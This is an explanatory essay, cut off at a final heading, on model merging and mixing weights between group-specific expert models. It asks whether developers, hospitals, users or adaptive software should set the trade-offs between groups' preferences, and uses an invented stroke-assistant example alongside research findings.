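# Who sets the mixing weights when group trade-offs are left until deployment

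## What are mixing weights, and how does merging postpone the choice of them?

Developers usually finish a chatbot by training it on human judgements. People compare or rate sample answers, and the developer adjusts the model to give more of the answers they liked. But different groups may like different answers. For example, clinicians might want an assistant for people who have had a stroke to state the risk of a second stroke bluntly, while patients might want it to be gentler. Someone has to decide how much each group's judgement counts. If the developer trains a single model on both groups' judgements, that decision comes before training. With model merging, the developer instead trains a separate model for each group and later combines them into one. The proportions in which the models are combined, called mixing weights, need not be chosen until then.

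Real groups also differ in the answers they prefer, though less neatly than in the invented case. Tvrda, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Information leaflets vs artificial intelligence*, showed 20 clinicians, 20 stroke researchers and 20 stroke survivors and carers pairs of answers to common stroke questions. One answer in each pair came from a charity's website and the other from ChatGPT, and participants were not told which was which. Clinicians preferred the ChatGPT answer in 34% of comparisons, survivors and carers in 49%, and researchers in 54%. Survivors tended to dislike very direct answers (one wanted hers "maybe a wee bit of sugar-coated"), yet some found an emotional tone patronising when the question was practical. Barone, Di Serio and colleagues (2026), in *Can "AI" be a Doctor?*, found a similar split. Patients preferred rewritten answers for their clarity and tone, but no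 model beat physicians on the experts' criteria. The paper describes the expert assessment as simulated.

A *reward* is a number that scores how well an output suits one group. Developers usually get it from a reward model, a separate model that they train to predict the group's judgements. A *welfare objective* is a rule for ranking outcomes by the rewards of all the groups. It may add up the rewards after multiplying each group's by a *welfare weight* μ, multiply the rewards together (the Nash rule), or look only at the lowest one (maximin). Suppose three draft answers to the question about a second stroke earn the following made-up rewards.

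| Answer | Clinicians' reward | Patients' reward | Weighted sum (μ = ½ each) | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.625 | 0.315 | 0.35 |
| Frank but gentle | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.360 | 0.60 |
| Vague | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.400 | 0.150 | 0.30 |

The weighted sum picks the blunt answer, and the other two rules pick the gentle one. No rule picks the vague answer, because both groups prefer either alternative. An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* when no group can do better without another doing worse. The blunt and gentle answers are both Pareto-optimal, but the vague answer is not. Pareto-optimality can therefore rule out answers like the vague one, but it can't determine which of the other two to choose.

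### Combine the rewards, or combine the models

In the older approach, the developer chooses the welfare weights before training. If Rᵢ is the reward of group i and μᵢ its welfare weight, the developer trains one model to maximize the sum Σ μᵢRᵢ. This fixes the balance between patients and clinicians in the trained model, so a developer who wants a different balance has to train again. The developer could also train a family of models in advance, each with different values of μ. But Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) explain in *Rewarded soups* that small changes in preference can produce large changes in the best model, so the family would require far more training runs than there are rewards.

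Their alternative starts from a shared base model. The developer makes one copy per reward and fine-tunes each copy on that reward alone. Where each reward belongs to a group, the result is a set of *group experts*. Each expert is a long list of numbers, its parameters θᵢ. Merging takes the weighted average Σ λᵢθᵢ, where the mixing weights λᵢ are non-negative and sum to one. If a parameter is 0.20 in the patients' expert and 0.10 in the clinicians' expert, and λ is 0.7 for patients and 0.3 for clinicians, the merged value is 0.17. Repeating this for every parameter produces one ordinary model, the same size as each expert. Because λ multiplies parameters while μ multiplies scores, equal λ may not have the same effect as equal μ.

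It is not obvious that this should work at all. A neural network is not a linear function of its parameters, and the average of two good networks could easily be a useless one. Rame and colleagues rely on a property called linear mode connectivity, which they state as a working hypothesis:

Rₖ(Σ λᵢθᵢ) ≥ Σ λᵢRₖ(θᵢ), for every reward k.

The first hypothesis is that the merged model scores at least as well on each reward as the weighted average of the experts' scores. If the patients' expert scores 0.8 on the patients' reward and the clinicians' expert scores 0.4, a half-and-half merge should score at least 0.6 on it. The second hypothesis is that varying λ across its full range traces out the Pareto-optimal models. Rame and colleagues prove that both hold approximately in a simplified setting, where each reward falls off quadratically around its best point. Outside that setting, the support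 is experimental. The main condition is that all the experts start from the same pre-trained model, which keeps their parameters close together. The first hypothesis fails for networks trained from scratch.

### The three phases of rewarded soups

"Rewarded soup" is the name Rame and colleagues give to a model merged in this way, and they divide the work into three phases.

In the training phase, the developer trains one expert per reward, each in its own run. No mixing weights exist yet, and nobody needs to know what the eventual user will want.

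The selection phase begins once somebody does know. That person brings their own reward, which Rame and colleagues write as R̂, and some sample prompts for testing. The procedure draws candidate settings of λ at random, builds the merged model for each, scores its outputs with R̂ and keeps the setting with the highest score. This requires no further training. With two experts, the search can be small. In one efficiency comparison, Rame and colleagues considered eleven values of λ, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. For the stroke assistant, this would mean building eleven blends of the two experts, trying each on a few hundred patient questions, and keeping the one that scores highest.

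λ becomes fixed at the end of selection. In the inference phase the merged model answers real requests, and its parameters, with the chosen λ baked in, stay as they are. A patient typing a question has no dial to turn. Whoever still holds the experts can go back, average them again in new proportions and put the new model into service. Someone who has received only the merged model cannot.

Selection therefore comes after training, but the method doesn't require it to come after release. Rame and colleagues want to leave it until users' preferences are known, partly for transparency, but a developer can also do it in-house and release the model that performs best. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) describes a recent case in which the developers chose the weights. They had adapted an existing model to Wolof, a West African language, and worried that it would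 lose the original's abilities. So they averaged the original with the adapted version, tried a range of coefficients, and settled on 0.4 for the original and 0.6 for the adapted one. When they merged three versions, a third each worked best. The weights applied to successive stages of one model rather than to different groups, but the operation is the same.

Rame and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an open language model, to summarise text, once with a reward for completeness and once with a reward for factual accuracy. They merged the two resulting models at values of λ from 0 to 1 and compared the results with those of models trained on weighted sums of the two rewards. They measured the area between each set of results and an ideal point, so smaller is better. On news articles, merging scored 0.367 and repeated training 0.340; on Reddit posts, merging was very slightly ahead, at 1.176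 against 1.186. Merging therefore came close to repeated training with only two training runs. They also averaged four expert models with equal weights to make a general assistant, again with good results. They expect merging to do worse when rewards conflict strongly, and it did in some of their image experiments.

Mixing can also combine the experts' outputs. In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) keep the experts separate and combine their predictions for each next token (a word or piece of a word). The weights can then change from one request to the next, but every expert has to run. The experts only need to divide text into tokens in the same way, whereas merging requires the same architecture and the same starting point.

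### Do group experts differ?

The rewards in these experiments measured qualities such as completeness and accuracy, or came from different general-purpose reward models. None represented a social group. If models trained on different groups' judgements were nearly identical, changing λ would have little effect, and it would hardly matter who set it.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, provide the most direct evidence that groups judge answers differently. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a language model's answers for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The prompts all concerned gender, and the model had no safety filtering, which left much room for disagreement. After adjusting for other characteristics, they found that men had 18% lower odds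 than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants. The corresponding differences in probability are smaller, so the abstract's statement that men rated responses "18% less toxic" is too strong.

Ali and colleagues then trained a separate model on each group's ratings, comparing women with men, liberals with conservatives, and White with Black participants. The two groups in each comparison contributed the same number of ratings. The researchers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. They did this with seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and used GPT-4o-mini to score the outputs for toxicity on a scale from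 0 to 1 and for emotional awareness as yes or no.

Models tuned on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models tuned on conservatives' ratings (p = 0.010), or about five more answers in every hundred. The gap between models tuned on White raters' and Black raters' ratings was 0.046 (p = 0.001). Models tuned on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models tuned on men's (p = 0.002).

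Those gaps are small in absolute terms, but one is large relative to the effect of tuning. Tuning on everybody's emotional-awareness ratings raised that score by only 0.083 over the untuned model, and the gap between liberals and conservatives is more than half of that. Tuning on everybody's toxicity ratings cut the toxicity score by 0.242, and the gap between women and men is about a seventh of that. Changing the mixing weight between the women's and men's experts would therefore probably change toxicity rather little.

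Ali and colleagues did not merge their models. A single automated judge scored the answers, and it agreed with two human experts about 85% of the time on a sample of 50. The results therefore show that the group experts behave differently, but not that women would prefer the women's expert. People within each group also disagreed considerably about toxicity, so a group expert fits an average of differing views. Agreement within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

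### What is already settled before anyone chooses λ

Before anyone picks a mixing weight, the developer has made several choices that the weight cannot undo, starting with how to divide people into groups. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, point out that later weighting cannot restore a group that has no component of its own. They also note that under equal weighting, splitting one perspective into two can increase its influence even though nobody's opinion has changed. In the stroke study, Tvrda and colleagues counted clinicians and researchers separately, and the rate at which clinicians preferred ChatGPT's answers differed from the survivors' rate by 15 percentage points. When pooled, the two professions preferred ChatGPT's answers 44% of the time, only five points from the survivors' rate. A developer who trained a single "professionals" expert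 would therefore have averaged away most of the disagreement before anyone chose λ. Training three experts and weighting them equally would have given professionals two-thirds of the total weight.

The reward data also matters. Wu and Bodhwani observe that people can only judge the answers in front of them and cannot choose a view that nobody offered. If every sample answer about a second stroke is either blunt or vague, neither group's reward will carry much information about one that is frank and kind. The results also depend on how the ratings are processed. Tuning reduced toxicity by 0.242 when Ali and colleagues kept every individual rating, by 0.158 when they replaced the ratings of each answer with the majority verdict, and by 0.039 when they kept only unanimous cases. The difference between the first two figures is more than twice the gap between the women's and men's models, so a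 data-processing decision that few outsiders would hear about affected toxicity more than the choice of whose ratings to use.

The experts limit what changing λ can achieve. With two experts, every possible merge lies on the straight line between them, and λ determines the point on that line. If no model on the line answers in a certain way, merging can't produce that behavior, even if both groups would like it. How well each expert was trained also matters. Ali and colleagues compared DPO with another training method on the same data and found toxicity reductions of 0.159 and 0.020. An expert that has barely moved from the base model presumably contributes little, even at a λ of one half. As Rame and colleagues acknowledge, "Pareto-optimal" here means optimal among the models that a given training procedure can reach, and better data or a better starting point could improve on all of them.

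Every expert starts from the same base model, and fine-tuning on preferences does little to change the information stored in it. Ali and colleagues used seven models, which scored between 23.6% and 56.9% on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores about 25%. None of their fine-tuning runs changed a model's score by more than 5.5 points. If the base model lacks information on which drugs help prevent a second stroke, no blend of the patients' and clinicians' experts is likely to supply it.

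## Why leave the choice of weights until deployment?

The argument for waiting predates model merging and comes from multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to pursue several goals at once. A reservoir controller, for example, might have to generate power, keep farms irrigated and avoid floods. The usual shortcut is to combine the goals into a single score. An engineer awards points for power, deducts points for floods and dry fields, trains the controller, and adjusts the points until its behaviour looks acceptable. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) criticise this routine on five grounds in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*.

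First, the engineer can't see all the possible results, so someone who stops at the first acceptable one may miss a much better one. Hayes and colleagues point to two studies of a clutch that had to engage quickly without losing much torque. The first team trained on a single score and got acceptable results. A later team tried several ways of weighing speed against torque loss, and some of the resulting controllers beat the originals.

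Hayes and colleagues also object to "putting decision power where it does not belong: with the engineers". The engineer has to guess what the real decision-makers want, who in the case of a reservoir would be a government. The engineer also has to guess which points will produce that result, since doubling the points for electricity need not double the electricity generated.

A single score also makes decisions hard to explain. Suppose a household robot breaks a vase, and its owner asks why it didn't swerve. A robot trained on one score can report only that swerving would have scored 3.451 lower. If it kept separate scores, it could report that swerving would almost certainly have saved the vase but made hitting the dog 0.5% more likely. The owner could then dispute the estimate, or accept it and say that the risk was worth taking.

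The last two complaints are about the preferences. Some, such as a wish for fair outcomes among several people, don't fit a weighted sum. People also change their minds, and then somebody has to retrain or update a system built around the old score.

Rame and colleagues apply these complaints to language models. They argue that choosing λ after training makes trade-offs better informed, more transparent and fairer, though transparency depends on somebody disclosing the weights. They also worry that when nobody chooses openly, a small number of paid raters, mostly in the United States, set the standard for everyone. They call this the "tyranny of the crowdworker", a phrase from Kirk and colleagues.

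### When can't the weights be chosen earlier?

Waiting is useful only if something stops people from choosing well beforehand. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) describes three scenarios and illustrates them with a public transport system that has to keep both journey times and pollution down.

In the *unknown-weights* scenario, the weights don't exist yet but will be easy to state later. The transport operator pays for its pollution with credits, whose market price changes constantly. Replanning the whole network every day may be impossible, so the operator computes a set of plans in advance that includes the best one for each possible price, and chooses from it when the price is known.

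In the *decision-support* scenario, nobody can state the weights even at the end. For example, a new train line would speed up journeys but spoil a beautiful view. The planners can't put a number on the view, but they can look at finished plans and pick one. Roijers and colleagues argue that choosing among real alternatives is much easier than weighing hypothetical ones, and that this is why decision analysts normally present the alternatives first. They add that stating weights is especially hard for a committee or legislature, whose members want different things.

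In the *known-weights* scenario, the weights are available before training. A single score may still be unsuitable, because some rules for combining goals can't be broken down into points for each step. But the method returns only one plan, so nobody chooses between plans later.

A rewarded soup can fit either of the scenarios in which the weights are chosen later. It fits the unknown-weights scenario if, for example, a hospital arrives with its own reward and software searches for the λ that maximizes it. It fits the decision-support scenario if a panel reads sample answers from eleven blends of the patients' and clinicians' experts and picks a blend. If the hospital and its patients had agreed on a balance before training, neither scenario would apply, and the developer could train for that balance directly.

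### How strong is the argument from cost?

*Pluralistic AI Alignment Requires Inference-Time Multi-Objective Control*, a position paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), puts more weight on cost, arguing that retraining a large model for every configuration of preferences is infeasible, so control has to move from training to deployment. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (2024) similarly argues that if a developer trains a "constitution" of written principles into a single model, changing those principles means retraining the model.

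The ICML paper separates objectives that people may trade off from constraints that should stay fixed. For the stroke assistant, bluntness might be adjustable, but a ban on inventing drug doses would not be. The distinction is sensible, but somebody has to decide which is which, presumably before deployment, and plain merging does not enforce that decision. If safety is one expert among several, a mixing weight of zero removes that expert's contribution.

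Cost is also a limited reason to wait. It counts against training a model for every preference, but a single agreed trade-off needs only one training run, and even a handful of trade-offs may be affordable. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model at six different balances of helpfulness and harmlessness, then compared ways to reach the balances in between without more training. On average, merging the two nearest models came closer to a model trained directly for the target than reusing the single nearest model (a combined gap of 1.14 against 1.69 on their reward models' scales). But merging wasn't reliably close, and they advise training directly when the exact behaviour matters. They merged neighbouring compromises, which is probably easier than merging models each trained on a single reward.

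Sometimes there is no trade-off to postpone. On one set of human ratings, Tsoi and Dönmez found that helpfulness and correctness favoured different answers in under 3% of answer pairs, and training improved both qualities at every weight they tried. They call a dial between two such qualities "a false choice". Helpfulness and brevity conflicted in 77% of pairs, so a choice was unavoidable. Measuring how often qualities conflict can't be the only test, because it failed on ratings assigned by GPT-4, apparently in part because long, repetitive answers distorted the scores. Tsoi and Dönmez compared qualities of answers rather than groups of people, but it is also worth checking whether groups' preferences conflict before building a dial for them.

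### One person's aims, or several groups'?

Most of the argument so far assumes one decision-maker who wants several things. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) notes that when a single agent has several objectives, researchers typically assume it serves one user with one way of valuing outcomes, or several users whose values can be combined into one. A patient choosing a treatment fits this assumption well. She wants the best chance of a cure and the fewest side effects, and she lives with the results of whichever balance she picks.

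This rationale doesn't fit group experts. In the invented stroke example, if clinicians set λ to get the blunt answer instead of the gentle one, their reward rises by 0.30 and the patients' falls by 0.25. Both answers are Pareto-optimal, so a method that offers every Pareto-optimal option will offer the blunt one without warning. The clinicians may prefer bluntness because they think it protects patients, but they would not be the ones reading the answer at home.

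Hayes and colleagues criticise researchers who settle one person's conflicting aims by holding a vote among those aims. "Objectives are not agents", they write. Voting rules exist to find compromises between people, and one person's aims can interact in ways that a vote would miss. Treating several people as though they were one person's aims is the opposite mistake, and a more serious one if the weights decide who gets a worse service.

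In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) objected that classical utilitarianism, the view that society should maximise the total satisfaction of its members, extends "the principle of choice for one man" to everybody. An individual may reasonably accept a loss now for a larger gain later, but utilitarianism, he argued, treats one person's gain as if it could make up for another's loss. Rawls also observed that people tend to stress whichever criteria advance their own ends. In arguments about fair wages, for example, highly trained people emphasise skill, while those without training emphasise need. If the same is true of mixing weights, they will depend largely on who sets them.

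*Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* covers the case where each objective is one party's interest, as with group experts. It suggests that the parties could agree, before or after the options are known, on which divisions are admissible. They might rule out any option if another has at least as high a total and shares it more evenly. This rule would remove some bad merges, but it wouldn't settle the stroke example, because the blunt answer has a slightly higher total (1.25 against 1.20).

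### Which complaints survive?

The complaint about searching blind is partly right, because a committee that can read answers from eleven blends is better informed than one arguing over abstract percentages. But when Hayes and colleagues say that a hand-tuned score may be far from the best, they mean best for a known user. When groups have opposed interests, no blend is best until somebody chooses a welfare objective, and looking at more blends won't determine which objective to choose.

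Only half of the complaint about engineers applies to trade-offs between groups. Engineers still have no special authority to decide between patients and clinicians, but whoever controls the experts at deployment doesn't necessarily have more. Postponing the decision takes it away from the engineers without settling who should make it. In the reservoir example, Hayes and colleagues leave the final decision to a local council or a government, which can at least claim to represent both the farmers and the people living on the shore. A company that deploys a chatbot can't claim to represent both patients and clinicians in this way.

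Better explanations matter more when groups are involved, because separate scores show which group lost and by how much. But that benefit comes from keeping the rewards separate and depends little on when the weights are chosen. A developer who trained one model on a weighted sum could still publish its score on every group's reward.

Preferences that don't fit a weighted sum also matter more with groups, since neither maximin nor the Nash rule is a weighted sum. Waiting until deployment helps less with these preferences than the complaint suggests, because whoever selects λ can judge the blends by any rule but is still choosing among weighted averages of the experts. Rame and colleagues concede that their theory covers only users whose reward is a weighted sum of the training rewards, although merging also helped in some of their experiments outside that case.

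Changing preferences are the hardest reason to judge. When one person's preferences change, the system should follow. But a mixing weight can also change because a different manager took over or one group complained more loudly, even though nobody's preferences changed. Hayes and colleagues give the example of military purchasing, where each new government has its own priorities and ought to be able to switch plans quickly. Switching quickly also puts groups that the previous weights protected at risk.

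### Should the groups agree before training instead?

The opposite view is that the groups should settle the trade-off first, publish it, and have the developer train one model to match. They would then have the argument once, in public, and the result would bind the powerful along with everyone else. Rawls's theory gives a further reason for choosing early. In it, people accept principles of justice before they know their own ends, so nobody can tailor the principles to suit themselves. Groups negotiating over a chatbot know more than that, since patients already know they are patients. But they may not yet know which products will use the model or which questions will matter most, which makes it harder to bargain for a narrow advantage.

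People have long thought about constitutions in this way. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Jon Elster describes the idea that a political community binds itself in advance because it expects to make unwise decisions later, just as Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast before they reached the Sirens and told them to ignore any later order to release him. Fixing a trade-off in training binds operators fairly well, because an operator who has only the finished model can't shift the trade-off towards one group by changing a few numbers.

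Supporters of postponement can reply that agreements like this are rare. In practice, a balance fixed before training is more likely to come from engineers and hired raters than from a public debate. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, accept that the choice must reflect the interests of everyone affected, but they expect that a rule for doing so would be very difficult to write in advance. Such a rule may encode the average preference and neglect minorities. Their alternative is for those affected to consult or vote on finished models. This gives people something concrete to vote on, but they still have to agree, and the researchers admit that the process would be slow and subject to the known defects of voting.

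The other reply is that agreements go out of date. Hayes and colleagues say of military purchasing that no government can expect today's decision to still be the best one in fifteen years. A medical chatbot could need revising much sooner, for example if its users turn out to be mostly carers rather than patients. Sometimes the groups discover that the objectives themselves need to change. In another example from Hayes and colleagues, a city treats pollution as one objective until a map shows that it is concentrated around a school, and the planners have to split the objective in two. A developer in that position would need a new reward and probably a new expert, not just new mixing weights.

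Both replies are fair, but they are stronger objections to fixing the weights early than to agreeing early. The groups could agree on a rule or a permitted range before training and choose λ later. Rame and colleagues lean this way. They worry that personalised models could reinforce people's biases and polarise public debate, and they endorse "personalization within bounds", an idea for which Kirk and colleagues propose a three-tier framework. The groups could also agree on a rule that doesn't require users to supply weights, such as maximin. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that applies maximin while the model generates its answer.

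People who agree on a range or a rule must still decide how it can be changed. Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks why a framework ratified two centuries ago should have such power over people today, and why a minority should be able to block amendments. If patients could veto any change to the permitted range, no hospital could remove their protection without their consent, but patients could also keep a bad range in place long after everyone else wanted to replace it.

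## Who can set the weights once a model is deployed?

Suppose patients and clinicians have agreed on a permitted range of λ for the stroke assistant, but not on a particular value. The developer that trained the two experts could choose the value, or the choice could fall to the hospital that runs the assistant (the operator) or the patient or nurse who types the question (the user). Software could also adjust the weights automatically.

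### What can each of them change?

That depends mostly on what they hold.

| What someone has | What they can do about λ |
|---|---|
| All the group experts | Build any blend, including one that leaves a group out |
| Two different blends of the same two experts, as downloaded files | Work out both experts, then build any blend |
| One downloaded blend | Train it further or merge it with a related model, but not separate it into its experts |
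| A setting in an app | Choose among the blends that somebody else allows |
| Only a chat window | Ask for a different kind of answer, with λ unchanged |

An operator who has two different blends of the same two experts can recover both experts, because merging only averages their parameters. Suppose the developer offers hospitals two files to download, one with 40% of the patients' expert and one with 60%, with the rest of each coming from the clinicians' expert, and wants hospitals to stay between those values. A hospital can take three times each parameter in the 60% file and subtract twice the matching parameter in the 40% file. The clinicians' share cancels out and, apart from rounding errors, the result is the patients' expert. Swapping the two files in the calculation gives the clinicians' expert. The developer can therefore enforce a permitted range on operators who use the model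 through its servers, but has no technical way to enforce it on those who download the files.

Downloading even one model gives someone some freedom to set the mixing weights. The Wolof developers, for example, made their blends from an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone may download). When Meta's LLaMA models became available, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) noted in *Personalisation within bounds* that anyone with enough skill and computing power could in principle build and host a system that adapts to its users. This makes it hard for an auditor or regulator to enforce any limits.

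### The developer, and the default it ships

The developer has the broadest information, since it holds the ratings from every group and can test how each blend scores with each of them. But it knows little about the patients of any one hospital, and a few people can supply much of its data. Kirk and colleagues cite one project in which five contractors supplied half of the feedback data, and another in which about 20 workers supplied 80%.

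Hospitals, rather than patients, generally buy medical AI assistants, so a developer that wants contracts has reason to favour the blend that managers and clinicians like. Kirk and colleagues argue more generally that if private companies supply personalised models, their customers set the agenda. A skewed choice by the developer also has the widest effect, because it affects every product that uses the model.

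A developer that leaves λ to others still has to ship the model with a default value, and people who never open the settings will get that value. In a made-up example, the default gives the patients' expert a weight of 0.3, and one user in ten changes it. Even if all of those users move it to 1, the average across all users is only 0.37. With a default of 0.5, the average would be 0.55 if the same users moved the weight to 1. Developers would have to measure how many people change the settings of a real assistant, but at rates like this one, the default affects the average weight more than users' changes do.

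A developer who limits the range of permitted weights is also making a choice about the weights. If the developer allows only values between 0.2 and 0.4 for the patients' expert, a hospital can't weight both groups equally, even though it formally has a choice.

### The operator

A hospital knows things that the developer doesn't, such as how many of its patients struggle with reading after a stroke and which answers lead to complaints. But it also has its own interests, and might prefer weights that keep conversations short or reduce calls from worried patients, whether or not those patients are better informed.

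Companies already use weights like these to settle trade-offs in their products. *Interpretable Personalized Experimentation* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2022) describes a system at Meta that decides which version of a feature each person gets. A new version might increase engagement but make the app slower, so the system predicts both effects and combines them in a weighted sum. The product team can supply the weights, for example to express how much delay it would accept for a given gain in engagement, and Wu and colleagues report that teams like to retune them.

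Meta's product team can set its weights, which apply to outcomes rather than groups, without consulting the people who will use the feature. A hospital could set λ the same way. Meta's system is meant partly to show whether a feature benefits some people while harming others, which an operator choosing λ would need to know. If the team supplies no weights, the system can set them all to 1, but each outcome's influence would still depend on its units. Measuring delay in milliseconds instead of seconds would multiply its influence by a thousand, unless the team first put the outcomes on a common scale.

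OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives one reason to trust operators with the choice. OpenAI wants to leave businesses that build on its models (it calls them developers) broad latitude, because it expects those that restrict their users too much to lose out to competitors. That is plausible for somebody choosing between two writing apps, but a stroke patient doesn't pick a hospital for its chatbot. OpenAI also acknowledges in the same document that users may not know what instructions the business has given the model, and patients can't go elsewhere because of a weight they have never heard of.

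### The user

Users know their own preferences better than anyone else. When a patient asks about her risk of a second stroke, the hospital has little reason to overrule her on how gently to put it.

But the user isn't always the person affected by the result. A nurse might use the same assistant to draft a discharge letter, and a carer might use it to decide how much to tell a parent. If the nurse, who may have met the patient only that morning, sets λ to suit herself, she gets a letter she is happy to sign, but the patient has to make sense of it at home.

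Users also need a way to set the weights, and writing them into the prompt seems to work only partly. In *MATO*, Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026) asked for different balances of helpfulness and humour, from all of one to all of the other in steps of 0.2. When they put the weights in the prompt, the answers scored well, but changing the weights gave poor control over the balance. Models trained for the purpose gave a smoother range of trade-offs, though their answers generally scored lower.

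Setting a dial also takes effort. Kirk and colleagues list the work of giving feedback as a drawback of personalisation and describe it as a form of unpaid labour. Letting software set the weights would spare people that work.

### Software that changes the weights

To set the weights, software needs live access to them and some signal of how well it is doing. The people who choose that signal may have a stake in the outcome, even though the software does not. For example, a program that adjusts λ to keep patients chatting would benefit an operator who earns money from long conversations.

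MATO starts from weights that the user supplies and changes them while the model is writing. It needs only one model and no group experts. The user describes each objective in words, such as "explain concepts for a beginner". Before each new token, the software runs the model once with each description in the prompt and once with none. If a token is more probable with the beginner's description than without it, it scores positively for that objective. The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, times a constant.

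The software adds up these scores over the answer so far, which gives each objective k a running total R̂ₖ. It then calculates new weights:

wₖ ∝ wₖ(start) × exp(−R̂ₖ / τ)

and scales them to sum to one. The more an answer has served an objective so far, the more that objective's weight falls, and the neglected objectives gain. The software uses the new weights to combine the model's predictions, refines the combination in a series of small steps, and picks the next token. The weights act on predictions and not on parameters, so they aren't mixing weights in the strict sense, but they raise the same question of control.

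Suppose a patient gives a weight of 0.7 to an objective describing what patients want and 0.3 to one describing what clinicians want. After two sentences, the running totals for these objectives are 2 and 1. With τ = 1, the value that Luo and colleagues use, the weight on the patients' objective falls from 0.70 to 0.46. With τ = 5, it would fall only to 0.66.

The number τ therefore acts as a soft limit on how far the weights can move from the patient's. If τ is very large, they barely move. As τ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the objective with the lowest total, which is the maximin rule. In MATO, the designer sets τ and so decides how far to follow the user and how far to apply maximin instead. Because the totals accumulate, the gap between two objectives can widen over a long answer, and the same τ then restrains the weights less.

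Whether the software is correcting the patient's choice or overriding it depends on what she meant. If she wanted the finished answer to lean 70% towards patients' wishes, changing the weights along the way might help. If she meant that clinicians' wishes should never have a weight above 0.3, the software has disregarded her. Luo and colleagues want to stop models from neglecting an objective altogether, which is a reasonable aim when the objectives are one person's competing wishes, but with two groups it amounts to deciding how to treat the group that is behind.

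Luo and colleagues tested MATO on 945 queries, each with four equally weighted preferences, and had GPT-4o score the answers from 1 to 5 on each preference. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, 73% of MATO's answers scored at least 3 on all four, compared with 66% when the preferences were only stated in the prompt and 68% for the best rival method. The average score on the worst-served preference was 3.22, compared with 2.96 for prompting and 3.10 for the rival. Changing the weights during writing accounted for only part of the improvement. In a smaller test with a much weaker model, turning off these weight changes lowered the worst-served score from 1.87 to 1.80. MATO also took 0.16 seconds per token, about three times as long as a model trained in advance for a fixed balance. The experiments involved no human subjects, so they can't show whether users would welcome the changes.

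In MATO, somebody must state the starting weights. Other software is designed to work without stated weights, for example by inferring them from the user's choices between pairs of answers. *Adaptive Alignment* (Harland, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) proposes going further and using the user's reactions. The developer first trains a set of models or policies that cover the possible trade-offs. The system then picks a default based on any available information about the user. For instance, it might favour short answers to a spoken question. It monitors signals such as facial expressions or tone of voice, and switches to another policy if they appear to indicate a mismatch.

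The new policy can be the one that best fits the revised estimate of the user's preferences, or just the next one in that direction. Small steps would probably feel steadier to the user but take longer to add up to a large change. Harland and colleagues mention rewarded soups as one way to produce the intermediate policies, in which case the user's frown could in effect change λ.

The proposal has not been tested in experiments, and reactions would be hard to interpret in a hospital. A patient who grimaces on learning her risk of a second stroke may be upset by the risk rather than the wording. The system can also observe only the person in front of it, so if clinicians use the assistant to write letters, it will learn from their reactions and not from those of the patients who read the letters. Harland and colleagues would also use what the system learns about its users to update the default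 weights for newcomers, so the first users could influence the weights that later users receive.

They acknowledge some of the other problems. The system can react only after it has behaved badly, and because it reviews itself, it may conceal faults. They suggest that it should explain its changes and make amends where it has caused harm.

Kirk and colleagues also worry about software that guesses people's values. They describe a system from Qiu and colleagues that treated the sentence "I miss my mum" as evidence that the speaker values benevolence. When a program has little information about someone, it may fall back on their nationality or demographic group, and that person may never learn which group it chose. With group experts, software that decides a user is probably a clinician would give her the clinicians' blend, even if she has just had a stroke and is now a patient herself.

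### How do earlier limits bind later choices?

Kirk and colleagues propose dividing control among three tiers. Tier One contains restrictions that the developer must enforce and nobody may lift. They cover output that is very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist content or threats of violence. In Tier Two, the developer or operator adds its own rules, such as requiring answers to follow the company's style guide or to give several views on a contentious subject. In Tier Three, users state their preferences. No party can override a rule from a higher tier, so if a developer blocks bomb-making advice, neither an operator nor a user can unblock it.

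For mixing weights, this means nested ranges. A developer might allow the patients' expert a weight from 0.2 to 0.8. A hospital could narrow that to between 0.4 and 0.6, and a patient could then choose 0.5 but not 0.7. Each party can narrow the range it receives but can't widen it. Kirk and colleagues note that this gives the most control to whoever acts first, which they see as both an opportunity and a threat. They compare it with the way app stores shape online platforms by refusing to carry them.

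The framework is a sensible way to keep one person's preferences from harming others, but it is less suited to trade-offs between groups. Tier One would probably not prevent cutting the weight on the patients' expert to 0.05, because that is not illegal in the way a terrorist manual is. The decision would then fall to Tier Two, whose rules follow the values and preferences of the organisation that releases, controls or hosts the model. A patient who receives a letter but never uses the assistant has no say in any tier. A range of weights agreed jointly by the affected groups would have to sit above Tier Two to protect them from the hospital.

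Kirk and colleagues don't settle which rules belong in which tier, except for those on illegal content. They also assume that developers and operators will act in good faith, either because it benefits them or because regulators will make them.

### What do OpenAI and Anthropic allow now?

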